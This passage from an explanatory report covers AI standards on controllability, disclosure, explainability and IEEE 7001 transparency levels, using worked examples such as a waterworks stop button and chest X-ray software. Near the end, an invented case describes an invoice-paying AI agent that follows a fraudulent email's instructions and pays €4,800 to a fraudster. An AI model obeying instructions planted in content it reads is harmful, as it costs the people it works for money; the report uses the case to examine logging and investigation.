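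The specification illustrates the difference with a loan system that blocks an application because it wrongly predicts that the borrower will not repay. The system has failed to operate as specified, but according to the example this does not mean that it entered an unsafe state. The applicant who needed the loan might well disagree, since people can differ on what counts as "unwanted consequences". In practice, the designers and their client will usually decide.

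A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where a controller can intervene, such as a function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. The waterworks has four: the dose setting, the switch between automatic and manual dosing, the outlet valve, and a function for loading a new model. A *span of control* is the subset of these points that serves a particular purpose. To deal with an overdose, the operator needs the dose setting, the switch and the valve. She does not need the function for loading a new model, and access to it would only add a way to worsen the problem.

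According to ISO/IEC, control is effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct span, and takes place when someone can control the system for that purpose with acceptable side effects. The worst case is an *out of control state*, in which the system can no longer receive or execute workable instructions. A broken connection, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem can cause this. For example, if the line between the control room and the waterworks fails, even a well-designed stop button in the control room cannot stop the system.

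The specification says designers should identify a system's possible states in advance, but it acknowledges that unidentified states "can always exist" because nobody can fully determine beforehand what a deep learning model will output. A control built for the known states may not suit the others.

### A controller need not be human

TS 8200 defines a controller as an authorised human or "another external agent". A note under its main diagram explains that the stick figure does not necessarily represent a human. The document also mentions that an external agent could use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to decide how to control a system. One AI system could therefore be the controller of another.

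This is reasonable for an engineering document, since thermostats and circuit breakers have long controlled machines without human help. But a buyer cannot infer human oversight from a claim that a product follows TS 8200, because a product can be highly controllable with nobody watching it. A hospital or local authority that wants a person in charge has to write that into the contract and say what the person must be able to do.

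### Handing over control

*Transfer of control* is the process of changing the controller. One controller gives up a set of control points (*disengagement*) and another takes them over (*engagement*). Engagement can include a confirmation that the transfer has taken place. The transfer does not itself correct anything, so when the operator at the waterworks takes over the dose setting, the dose stays the same until she changes it.

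Failures can happen when control passes from the AI system to the operator. If the system releases the dose setting before the operator has confirmed that she has it, nobody is setting the dose. If it does not release the setting properly, she may lower the dose and see the software raise it again. The same failures can happen when control returns to the system. The introduction to TS 8200 warns of uncertainty on both sides of a transfer and says designers should try to remove or reduce it. The operator may not know what the system has already tried, and the system may have no information about whether she is at her desk.

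The definition of *cost of control* covers resources such as time, energy and materials, as well as external effects. At the waterworks, closing the outlet uses up the town's reserve. Some effects of a change of state are also irreversible, such as the delivery of water to people's homes.

According to the published introduction, a transfer "ideally" happens within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The original project proposal, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, used the firmer wording "should be easily executable". Neither text gives a figure for a reasonable time, and no single figure could suit both a waterworks and a car. Designers have to work it out from how quickly their system can do harm.

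### When a stop button is too slow

Suppose that a fault in the AI system suddenly raises the chlorine dose to a dangerous level. The overdosed water will reach the outlet valve in twelve minutes. To prevent harm, all of the following have to fit into that time:

detection + alert + understanding + action + time for the action to take effect < time to harm

The chlorine sensor is three minutes downstream of the pump, and the alarm waits another minute for a second high reading, so detection takes four minutes. The operator is looking after several plants and needs one minute to notice the alarm and open the right screen. She then spends seven minutes working out whether the dose or the sensor is wrong and what the AI system has been doing. Taking over the control points and ordering the valve to close takes a minute, and the valve needs two minutes to shut. The whole process takes fifteen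 minutes, which is three minutes too long. At a flow of 50 litres a second, up to 9,000 litres of overdosed water get into the pipes.

The managers could try several remedies:

| Minutes needed for | Present arrangement | One-press stop button | Clearer display | Automatic closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Understanding | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
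| Valve closing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **14** | **11** | **6** |
| **Result, with 12 minutes available** | 3 too late | 2 too late | 1 to spare | 6 to spare |

The stop button closes the valve with one press. Even if using it took no time, up to 6,000 litres would still escape, because most of the delay comes before the operator is ready to press it. A display that shows a second sensor beside the first helps more because it shortens the time she needs to understand the problem, but it leaves a margin of only one minute. If she takes three minutes on average, she will take longer on some nights, and at five minutes she is too late again. The managers would need to time their slowest operators in drills as well as the average one.

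The operator could also press the button as soon as she sees the alarm and investigate afterwards. That would take seven minutes in all, well within the limit. However, she would then be doing what a relay could do a minute faster, and her judgement would play no part in the decision to close the valve.

Automatic closure is fastest, but it also shuts the valve on false alarms. If a dirty sensor sets off 38 of the plant's 40 alarms each year, the valve will shut unnecessarily 38 times. That is tolerable if the town has six hours of water in reserve, and much less so if the plant supplies a hospital directly. The automatic device would count as a controller under TS 8200. People would still decide in advance when it acts, and the operator would spend her seven minutes investigating with the plant already in a safe state, then decide when to reopen the valve.

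The managers could also install a larger tank that held the water for five more minutes, which would give the operator seventeen minutes, enough for the present arrangement. Similarly, a bank whose software holds large payments for an hour gives its staff time to stop a wrong one. If the money leaves at once, a stop button can only prevent the next mistake. A person cannot interrupt a decision that takes effect in a fraction of a second, but can approve it beforehand, set limits on it or repair the damage afterwards. The planned European standard on oversight seems to address the same problem, since the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has headings for the reaction timeframe and for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

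A slow fault is difficult to notice. Suppose that dirt on the sensor makes it read slightly too high, and the AI system gradually lowers the dose in response. The alarm stays silent because the readings look normal, and the water becomes unsafe after 36 hours. A laboratory test could detect the problem from the start. If the laboratory takes a sample every 24 hours and needs six hours to analyse it, the staff will know within 30 hours at worst. That leaves six hours for a handover that takes minutes, so even a slow stop button is good enough. With weekly samples, the staff could find out days after the water had become unsafe, too late for any stop button to prevent it.

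### Requirements, levels and tests in TS 8200

TS 8200 is 34 pages long. The free sample from iTeh Standards ends partway through clause 6.1, and the rest is for sale. The sample includes the definitions and the discussion of system states, but not the detailed clauses on transferring control, uncertainty, estimating costs, requirements, controllability levels and testing. The headings of those clauses are public, but they don't show which verbs the clauses use.

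The introduction to TS 8200 describes the specification as primarily guidance, and clause 5 uses "should" and "can" throughout, never "shall". Clause 7.2, however, is titled "Requirements on controllability of AI systems" and has a separate part for systems that continue learning during use. A supplier that claims to follow TS 8200 ought to be able to show a customer which of those requirements it has met.

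Clause 7.3 sets out *controllability levels*. The number of levels and the differences between them are in the paid part of the document. The introduction mentions only a range from no external control to direct control, taken from the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989.

Clause 9 covers testing under two headings, *verification* and *validation*. In engineering generally, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. At the waterworks, engineers could verify that the valve closes on command from every known state (functional testing) and that it does so within two minutes (non-functional testing). The specification lists these two kinds of testing separately. Even a plant that passed every verification test could fail validation, so the managers would also have to find out whether a night-shift operator with several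 other plants to watch can complete the whole handover before the water reaches the outlet.

Clause 9 also covers retrospective validation, which normally means checking a system already in service against records of its past operation. Two annexes give examples of how to document verification and validation results. Both are informative, so following them is optional.

### ISO/IEC 42105, the unfinished guide to human oversight

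TS 8200 leaves open whether the controller is a person, but ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), deals only with oversight by people. The newer document extends TS 8200 and applies to organisations of all types and to every stage of a system's life. SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, WG 3, is responsible for it.

The latest listings still show the document as a draft. A twelve-week ballot on it ended in February 2026, and ISO and IEC can change the text in response to comments. British readers could buy it as a draft for comment, BSI's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). The catalogue entries include the scope but none of the advice, so readers cannot tell from them whether the draft covers how much time overseers need, how many systems one person can supervise, or how an organisation should test its overseers. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001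 leaves out all three.

ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, so its publication would not make human oversight compulsory. But if a retail chain applying ISO/IEC 42001 listed one of the document's recommendations as a necessary control in its statement of applicability, an auditor could check whether the chain had carried it out.

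## What the ISO/IEC documents ask organisations to record and disclose

Most of ISO/IEC 42001's firm requirements on recording and disclosure concern records that an organisation keeps for its own use. Its controls add duties to inform users and to work out what the organisation must report to authorities and others. The organisation largely decides what users receive, while the law determines what authorities receive. No clause creates a general duty to inform the public.

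In the invented example used here, a company ("the developer") sells software that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and a hospital runs it in its emergency department and intensive care unit. The developer follows ISO/IEC 42001 and has included all the controls discussed here in its statement of applicability. In the standard's vocabulary, the hospital is an AI customer, its doctors are users, its patients are "AI subjects" and the regulator is a relevant authority. All of them are interested parties, but some controls apply only to users, which excludes the patients.

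### Records for the organisation itself

Clause 7.5 covers "documented information", which includes instructions for work and records of its results, in any format. Other clauses require such records for risk and impact assessments, staff competence, audits, management reviews and failures. The developer has to identify each document, for example with a date and an author, and have someone review and approve it. It must also protect its documents from loss of confidentiality and decide how long to keep them, though the clause sets no period. The clause doesn't require the developer to publish its impact assessment, but an auditor could fault it for leaving the assessment on an open server.

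Control A.6.2.7 requires the developer to determine what technical documentation each relevant category of interested parties needs, and to provide it in an appropriate form. The control gives users, partners and supervisory authorities as examples. The developer decides which categories are relevant and what they need, so a four-page summary for a hospital and a full design file for a regulator could both conform.

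According to Annex B in the full text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, this documentation can include the system's purpose, instructions, acceptable error rates, design choices, test records and the impact assessment. The advice on operation is firmer. The developer "should" document what people need to run the system responsibly, such as how to return to an earlier version after a failure. The developer should also keep the documentation accurate and up to date, and have management approve it.

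Event logs are automatic records of what a system does. Under control A.6.2.8, the organisation "shall determine" at which phases logging "should be enabled", but at the minimum when the system is in use. An auditor would probably read this as a requirement to keep logs during use, although strictly the "shall" applies only to the decision about when to log.

The control does not specify what a log has to contain. Annex B mentions the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. If the software missed a collapsed lung and reported "nothing found", that output would be within the intended range, so a log limited to those examples would include the X-ray and the time, but not the result the doctor saw or the version of the model that produced it. Investigators could run the X-ray again, but they might get a different result if the developer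 had since updated the model.

They might also find no log at all. Annex B recommends keeping logs for as long as the system's intended use requires, within the organisation's own retention policies. If the policy is to keep logs for 30 days and the patient complains after three months, the log is gone, unless a law required the organisation to keep it longer. The guidance on logging is also about systems an organisation deploys itself, but here the hospital runs the software, so the developer and the hospital have to agree on who keeps the logs. Control A.10.2 requires the developer to ensure that such responsibilities are allocated between the two.

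Control A.7.5 covers *data provenance*, the history of where data came from and what people did to them. The developer must define and document its own process for recording this history over the life cycles of both the data and the AI system. According to Annex B, a record can cover the creation, updating and validation of data and any transfer of control over them, and the developer should consider whether it needs to verify the history it was given.

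Such records are useful when the data turn out to contain errors. If the developer trained its model on 60,000 X-rays from five hospitals and then learns that one hospital mislabelled 4,000, a good provenance record shows which images to remove and which versions of the model were trained on them. Without one, the developer might have to recheck all 60,000. Controls A.4.3 and A.7.3 also require the developer to document the data it uses and how it acquired and selected them. None of the three controls requires the developer to show these records to anyone outside the organisation.

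### What users have to be told

Under control A.8.2, the developer must determine and provide "the necessary information" to users. Annex B lists twelve kinds of information the developer can choose from, including the system's purpose, its accuracy, how and when to override it, and relevant findings from the impact assessment.

Suppose it tested the software on 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 900 from fixed machines and 100 from the portable machines that staff wheel to a patient's bed. The software found 846 of the 900 (94%) and 70 of the 100 (70%), or 916 in all. The manual says the software detects "about 92% of collapsed lungs", which is true. But the intensive care unit relies on portable machines, so its doctors should expect the software to miss 30 in 100 cases instead of 8.

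A.8.2 does not require the developer to break the figure down. Annex B mentions harms that apply in specific contexts only as something that information for users can include. Annex B also recommends that the developer document its criteria for deciding what to tell users, and check that the information is complete, up to date and accurate. The objective of the A.8 group is to ensure that interested parties have what they need to understand and assess the risks. An auditor could reasonably ask how a manual without the 70% figure achieves that for an intensive care doctor, but would have little reason to ask without having seen the test results.

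Control A.8.4 requires a documented plan for communicating incidents to users. It sets no deadline and does not define an incident, so a developer that supplies hospitals could promise to warn them within 24 hours of confirming a fault, or to mention faults in its quarterly release notes. The plan need not cover patients, because they are not users. Annex B advises the developer to understand its legal and contractual obligations, which can specify the types of incident to report, the timing and the authorities to notify. Internal auditors have to check whether staff follow the plan.

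### Reports from the public and reports to authorities

Control A.8.3, "External reporting", requires the developer to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts to the developer. Despite its title, it does not require the developer to publish reports. Patients are interested parties, so the channel must be open to them as well as to doctors.

Control A.8.3 does not require the developer to investigate a report or reply to it, and its guidance is a single sentence. Annex B gives much more detailed guidance on control A.3.3, which covers concerns about the organisation's role. That guidance is directed at employees and contractors, and it recommends anonymity or confidentiality, protection from reprisals, qualified staff with the power to investigate, and a response within an appropriate time. The text of A.8.3 provides none of this for a patient who writes to the developer about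 a missed diagnosis.

She may not write at all, because she may not know that software examined her X-ray or which company made it. Annex B suggests notifying users that they are interacting with an AI system, but the user here is the doctor. Unless the hospital tells its patients about the software, few will use the reporting channel.

Control A.8.5 comes closest to a duty to report to authorities. It requires the developer to determine and document its obligations to report information about the system to interested parties, but it does not create those obligations. For example, if a law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the medical regulator, the developer must list that duty. If no law or contract requires any reports, the developer can conform with an empty list. Annex B recommends making sure that the right information, such as technical documentation, known risks,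 impact assessments and logs, reaches the right authorities.

### Why a firm can keep its impact assessment private

Clause 6.1.4 allows an organisation to share the results of its impact assessment but does not require it to, and the controls in Annex A add no duty to publish them. Control A.5.3 requires the developer to keep the results for a period it defines. The guidance on technical documentation, user information and reporting to interested parties uses only the verb "can" when it mentions passing on the assessment or its results.

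Suppose the assessment contains the 70% figure and concludes that intensive care patients could die if doctors rely on the software. The developer can keep the assessment private and sell the product without breaching ISO/IEC 42001, provided it has considered this finding in its risk assessment and a manager has accepted the remaining risk.

A law, a contract with the hospital or the developer's own AI policy could require the developer to publish the assessment. The developer might also conclude under A.6.2.7 that the regulator needs the assessment, and would then have to provide it. A hospital that wants to read the assessment should therefore ask for it in the tender.

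Organisations have decent reasons to keep parts of an assessment confidential. It can contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, and staff may write more frankly if they do not expect the public to read it. These reasons are weaker for a summary that gives the main harms and the error rates for each type of machine.

### Carrying out an assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

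ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives fuller guidance on impact assessments for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). In the final draft, dated January 2025, the clauses on planning an assessment use "should" and "can" but never "shall".

The organisation should first decide when to carry out assessments and how thorough to make them, taking into account the law, its contracts, the level of risk and the stages of development. It should consider a new assessment when the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance, its surroundings or the applicable law change. If the organisation controls the change, the assessment should come first. The developer would therefore reassess its software before releasing a retrained model, and before offering software designed for adults for use on children.

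If the hospital buys new X-ray machines or decides on its own to start using the software on children, the developer can reassess only if someone tells it about the change. ISO/IEC 42005 would also advise the hospital, as a user of AI, to carry out its own assessment.

An organisation can use a short preliminary assessment to decide whether a system needs a full one. If it reserves full assessments for "high-risk" systems, it should document how it defines "high-risk". This saves work, but organisations that also follow ISO/IEC 42001 should be careful, because that standard has no exemption for low-risk systems. To be safe, the short assessment should at least determine and record the possible consequences for people, since a form marked only "low risk" would be hard to defend in an audit.

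Clause 6 of the published edition covers what to document. For the X-ray software, the file would include:

- a description of the system, its purpose, and its intended and unintended uses;
- the training data and their quality, the algorithms and the model;
- the places, languages and working conditions in which hospitals will use it;
- the people it affects directly, such as patients, and other interested parties;
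- the benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse;
- the measures for dealing with them.

*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use that the developer did not intend but that results from readily predictable behaviour of the intended users. For example, a tired doctor might take the absence of a flag as proof that a lung is healthy. The developer should consider this misuse even if its manual warns against it.

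According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, an assessment should evaluate how large and how likely each impact is, and organisations should consult people directly or indirectly affected, including vulnerable groups. The approval procedure should specify who signs off and when the organisation needs outside validation. These steps are only recommendations, although CMS uses the terms "key requirements" and "must".

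The results of an impact assessment then go into risk management. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, by the British technology trade association techUK, explains that impact assessments identify foreseeable impacts, while risk assessments set strategies for mitigating them. The two overlap in practice because an impact assessment also records measures against harm. ISO/IEC 42005 has annexes on how to use it with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk.

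In its impact assessment, the developer might find that missed cases on portable machines could kill patients. In its risk assessment, it would combine this consequence with the 30% miss rate and compare the result with its risk criteria. It might then decide to collect more portable images, retrain the model and display a warning on every portable X-ray in the meantime. Because retraining is a significant change, the developer would assess the new model before release. If the miss rate fell to 12%, it would update the assessment, the manual and perhaps the warning.

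ISO/IEC 42005 also goes slightly further than ISO/IEC 42001 on openness. Its final draft recommends making documentation of the assessment process, which can include completed assessments, available to relevant interested parties "where appropriate". The draft uses "should" where ISO/IEC 42001 uses "can", though the organisation still judges what is appropriate.

### A common list of things to disclose

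ISO/IEC 12792 is a *taxonomy*, or systematic classification, of the information that people might want about an AI system. It gives suppliers a common list, because two suppliers can both promise a hospital "full transparency" and mean different things. ISO and IEC published it in November 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) is the same text, adopted as a European standard. National standards bodies in Europe had until May 2026 to adopt it. Separate European drafts on logging and transparency are meant to support the AI Act, as "Why European law relies on separate standards" explains.

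The taxonomy sorts information into four levels. The context level covers effects on society and the environment, including working conditions and consumers' needs. For the X-ray software, this could include how it changes radiologists' jobs. The system level covers intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, logging and performance. The model level covers the algorithm and how the developer built the model. The dataset level covers the origin, preparation, biases and maintenance of the data.

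Clause 6 and an annex discuss the needs of different *stakeholders* (the document's word for interested parties). A customer might use the information to judge whether a system suits its situation, and an auditor might use it to check whether the system meets requirements. A hospital would probably start with the system level and look for performance on portable machines, while a regulator investigating a bias might go straight to the datasets.

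An organisation can combine documentation from several sources. If the developer built its X-ray software on a general image model that another company had released openly, it can refer to that company's description of the model and add its own description of the whole system. It can leave out the other company's list of recommended uses if the list is irrelevant to X-rays. This avoids repetition, but the hospital then depends on a description written by a company with which it has no contract.

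ISO/IEC 12792 does not require organisations to disclose everything on its list. Clause 5.3 states that some items will not apply to a given system and that others may be inappropriate to disclose, such as proprietary source code or the pay of the people who labelled the data, which can raise privacy concerns. An organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of each item to decide what level of transparency is appropriate. IEEE 7001, covered in the next section, instead grades transparency in levels.

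The taxonomy becomes more useful when a buyer makes it a tender condition. The hospital could require bidders to supply the information in clauses 8.4 (uses and limitations) and 8.7 (quality and performance), with separate figures for each type of X-ray machine, rather than a general commitment to openness.

### Explaining why the system flagged a patient

A doctor could read a complete description of the X-ray software and still not know why it flagged a particular patient. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in September 2025, covers methods for explaining such results. It defines explainability as a property that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Because the definition depends on the audience, an explanation that works for an engineer may not work for a patient.

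The specification discusses what different groups want. Developers look for causes of errors that they can fix. The examples of users include two doctors. One is considering overruling a diagnostic tool because its suggestion is atypical, and needs to know how far to trust this result. The other has to tell a patient about a serious illness, and needs reasons that she can put into ordinary words.

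Explanations can be *global*, describing how a model generally reaches its results, or *local*, describing how it reached a particular result. Some models are simple enough for people to follow directly. For others, developers produce a *post hoc* explanation by analysing the model after training. A coloured patch over the part of an X-ray that most influenced the model's result would be a local, post hoc explanation.

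TS 6254 also distinguishes between a *rationale*, which identifies what affected the system's decision, and a *justification*, which gives reasons that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not the system used them. An explanation can express either.

This can matter a lot in medicine. Suppose many of the training X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model learned to detect the tube. The software flags a patient who has a drain and displays the text "lung edge visible away from the chest wall". The doctor agrees with this medically sound justification, but the software's actual rationale was the drain. It may therefore miss the next patient, who has the same lung edge but hasn't yet been treated with a drain.

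One way to detect this is to check an explanation's *behavioural accuracy*, which is how well the system's actual decisions match what the explanation would lead people to expect. If the software really responded to the lung edge, it would also flag untreated patients, and testing it on 100 of them would show whether it does.

Explanations can also mislead people who use them in good faith. The contents list of the March 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes an annex on concerns and limitations, with headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, privacy and information overload. The specification describes the available methods and gives guidance on when they apply, but it does not require the developer to explain anything to the doctor or the patient.

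### Who receives what at the hospital

The table below applies to a developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001, has selected the relevant controls, and has no other legal or contractual duties. "Required" means that a clause or selected control uses "shall". "Recommended" means that the documents use "should", and "optional" means that they use "can". A dash means that the documents have no specific provision for giving the item to that group.

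| Item | Developer | Doctors | Patients | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (A.6.2.7) | Required to decide what each group needs | Required; developer decides the content | Required only if the developer decides they need it | Required if the developer considers it a relevant party |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Required while the system is in use; contents optional | – | – | Optional |
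| Data provenance (A.7.5) | Required to have a process for recording it | – | – | Optional |
| Information for users (A.8.2) | Recommended to document how it chose the content | Required; accuracy figures and advice on overriding optional | – | – |
| Way to report harm (A.8.3) | Required to provide it | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident communication (A.8.4) | Required to have a plan | Required to be covered by the plan | – | – |
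| Reporting obligations (A.8.5) | Required to document them | – | – | Recommended to receive what the law calls for |
| Impact assessment results (clause 6.1.4) | Required to document and consider them | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Explanation of a single result (TS 6254) | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The only thing the developer must provide to patients in every case is a way to report harm. Medical law usually requires much more, especially disclosure to the regulator. In its contract, the hospital could also require the developer to give detection rates for each type of machine, report faults within 24 hours and log every result with the model version. The hospital could keep those logs for as long as it keeps the X-rays, and tell patients that software examines their images and where to write if something goes wrong.

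## How IEEE 7001 measures the transparency of a system

IEEE 7001-2021, the *Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, grades transparency from 0 to 5. The ISO/IEC taxonomy in the previous section lists information that an organisation could disclose, and the organisation decides how much to provide. An assessor using IEEE 7001 checks whether a system has particular features, such as a data recorder or a function that explains its last action, and gives the system a separate level for each of five groups of people.

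IEEE approved the standard in December 2021, published it in March 2022 and offers it free of charge (IEEE, 2022). Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, and his co-authors had already explained the reasoning behind it in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021). That paper describes a draft, as the "P" for "project" indicates.

The standard covers any system that can make its own decisions in response to data or other stimuli, with varying degrees of human involvement. The scope statement in Standard.no's *IEEE 7001* includes driverless vehicles and care robots, as well as software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems.

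IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be truthful, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder. This definition is stricter than the one in ISO/IEC 22989, which requires only that appropriate information be available to the relevant people.

### Five groups and five scales

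The same information can be clear to one person and useless to another. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) gives the example of a language model's raw word probabilities, which an engineer can read but which mean nothing to a compliance officer who has to certify whether the model invents medical claims. IEEE 7001 therefore has a scale for each group:

- **Users** need to understand what the system is doing and why, so that they can predict its behaviour and trust it to the right degree.
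- **The public and bystanders** need to recognise that they are dealing with a machine and know what data it collects about them.
- **Safety certification agencies** need evidence of how the developer tested the system, and at higher levels the source code and the means to repeat the tests.
- **Incident and accident investigators** need to reconstruct what happened and why.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need to interpret the investigators' findings, and may want to know how the company managed quality and ethical risks.

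The five levels are independent, so a care robot could explain its actions well to the person it looks after but keep no log. An average of its scores would not show this.

The working group wrote each level of transparency as a requirement for a property that a tester can find to be present or absent, because transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. Level 1 contains measures that well-designed systems already had in 2021 or could easily add. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some called for techniques that researchers were still developing.

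### The scale for users

Winfield and colleagues give a shortened version of this scale for robots that leaves level 5 undefined. In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote more general wording from the August 2021 draft, which defines level 5. They found no significant differences between that draft and the published standard in the parts they used. The last column below has suggestions for what a tester could look for in a care robot.

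| Level | Version for robots | General version | What a tester could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Little or no transparency | – |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Accessible information with scenarios and general principles of operation | The manual explains what the robot does if its user falls, and the user can find and read that page |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | Interactive training material | A new user can rehearse a fall in the simulation |
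| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | The robot leaves the room, the user asks why, and it gives a reason in speech or text |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation | The robot can tell the user what it would do if she forgot her medicine |
| 5 | Not defined | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | The explanation changes when a nurse takes over from the user |

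These levels are not cumulative. A designer can provide the simulation without the manual, so an assessor has to list every level that the robot meets. A buyer who saw only "Level 4" would not know whether the robot comes with any instructions.

### The scale for investigators

Investigators of driverless car accidents have often had only simple event recorders. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the data showed what went wrong but not why. The scale for investigators moves from what went wrong to why, and on this scale each level includes the ones below it. The definitions below are the 2021 paper's shortened version for robots, and the published wording may differ. The checks are again suggestions, this time for a care robot that has bumped into its user.

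| Level | Requirement | What a tester could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident and can play them back | A recording of the minutes before a staged collision |
| 2 | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs (such as wheel movements), with dates and times | When the user said "stop" and when the wheels stopped |
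| 3 | The log also includes high-level decisions and follows an existing open or industry standard | An entry such as "go to kitchen", in the format of a named standard |
| 4 | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions | An entry such as "user asked for water" |
| 5 | The designers also provide tools for visualising the log | An outside investigator can reconstruct the collision with them |

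Level 3 was difficult to reach in 2021 because robots other than cars generally had no standard for such logs. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposed one for robots that interact with people. The recorder it describes records data without affecting the robot and overwrites its oldest records when its memory is full.

The proposal requires each record of the robot's operation to contain little more than the time and a checksum, a number that helps detect corrupted data. Sensor readings, movements, decisions and reasons are optional. A manufacturer could therefore follow the proposal without recording what levels 2 to 4 require.

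### Assessing a toy and specifying a vacuum cleaner

IEEE 7001 has two uses. A *system transparency assessment* scores an existing system, and a *system transparency specification* sets the levels a new system should reach.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear. It has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, shuffles and crawls, and talks to children through an internet chatbot. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe it cared about her, that hackers could get into it, and that it kept no log. In scoring the bear, Winfield and colleagues assume that the manufacturer has since added a data recorder.

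| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents covers use, the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust, protection against hacking, and how to check that personal data are gone. Parents and children also get an interactive online guide. |
| Public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes from sleep mode. |
| Certification agencies | 2 | The bear has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see descriptions of the system and how the maker validated it. |
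| Investigators | 2 | The bear has a data log. |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | They can see the ethical risk assessment. |

A tester could check most of this in an afternoon. The table also shows what the manufacturer has not provided. A level 2 log does not have to include decisions or reasons, so if the bear said something frightening, investigators might find out what the child had asked but not why the chatbot gave that answer.

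The specification example is about nextVac, a fictional company that makes vacuum-cleaning robots for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes. After visiting some of them, nextVac chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. To meet level 3 for certifiers, it has to build a simulation of the robot that they can use. To meet level 4 for lawyers, it has to keep complete audit trails of its quality management, ethical risk assessment and ethical governance.

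nextVac also has to explain where it stops. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds will indicate. It does not log the reasons for decisions because the robot has so few behaviours and does not learn. These explanations may be the most useful part of the exercise, since a hospital that disagrees with one of them can object before the company builds anything. A hospital could also put "level 3 for investigators" into a tender.

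### Scoring an AI agent that pays invoices

The following illustration does not come from IEEE. A bookkeeper at a small firm uses an AI agent based on a language model to read invoices in her email, compare them with orders and pay them through the firm's bank. One morning the agent reads an email, apparently from a supplier, that says the supplier's bank details have changed and asks for payment to the new account that day. The agent sends €4,800 to the account, which belongs to a fraudster.

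The higher levels of the user scale are easy for this agent. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered "why" and "what if" functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can answer both kinds of question with little extra engineering, and it can comment on its work as it goes, which might be enough for level 5. To reach level 2, the vendor would have to build a practice version of the agent with made-up invoices.

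A robot can meet Level 1 with a manual, but the level is harder for this agent to meet well. The vendor can describe the agent's general principles, but it cannot reliably predict how the agent will react to every email, and the description may become wrong when the vendor switches to a newer model. The working group intended each level to be more demanding than the last, but for this agent the order is almost reversed.

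Designers already disagreed with the order of the levels before such agents were common. In a late 2021 survey by Schor and colleagues, 16 of 32 respondents thought interactive training material (level 2) would be difficult to provide, while 11 of 31 thought an explanation of the latest activity (level 3) would be.

The user scale also leaves out information that users of generative AI might want. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith et al. (2026) asked people to rank several kinds of transparency, including a developer's instructions to a system, the system's training data, and a way to request a review of a harmful answer. The user levels require none of these, although the certifier scale deals with training data.

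The investigator scale fits the agent less well. At level 1, the agent's "surroundings" are emails, web pages and messages from the bank. Web pages change, so the vendor would have to save a copy of each page the agent opened.

At level 2, the sensor inputs are the documents the agent reads, the user commands are the bookkeeper's instructions, and the actuator outputs are payments. The agent treated the fraudulent email, which was an input, as a command. A log that lists the email as an input is accurate, but it omits the most important fact about the incident, that the agent followed a stranger's instructions.

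Level 3 requires a standard format. The black-box proposal for social robots has fields for infrared sensors, gyroscopes and battery level, which the agent would leave empty. The agent could use the fields for text and decisions, but it is unclear what counts as a high-level decision. The decision to pay invoice 311 surely counts. Treating the email as true mattered more, but the agent may never have recorded that as a separate step.

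For level 4, the vendor could log the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts, but that reasoning may not be what led to the payment. If the vendor rents the model from another company, it may have no access to the model's internal workings. Winfield and colleagues foresaw a similar difficulty with robots, whose control systems do not normally give outsiders access to the reasons for decisions.

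If the vendor keeps dated copies of everything the agent reads, is told and does, the agent reaches level 2. An investigator would also want the model version, the vendor's standing instructions and the agent's permissions at the bank, but the shortened scale includes none of these. The standard excludes the transparency of one system to another, so if the supplier used its own agent to send invoices, the standard would not cover the information that passed between the two agents.

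### Explanations that pass the test and mislead

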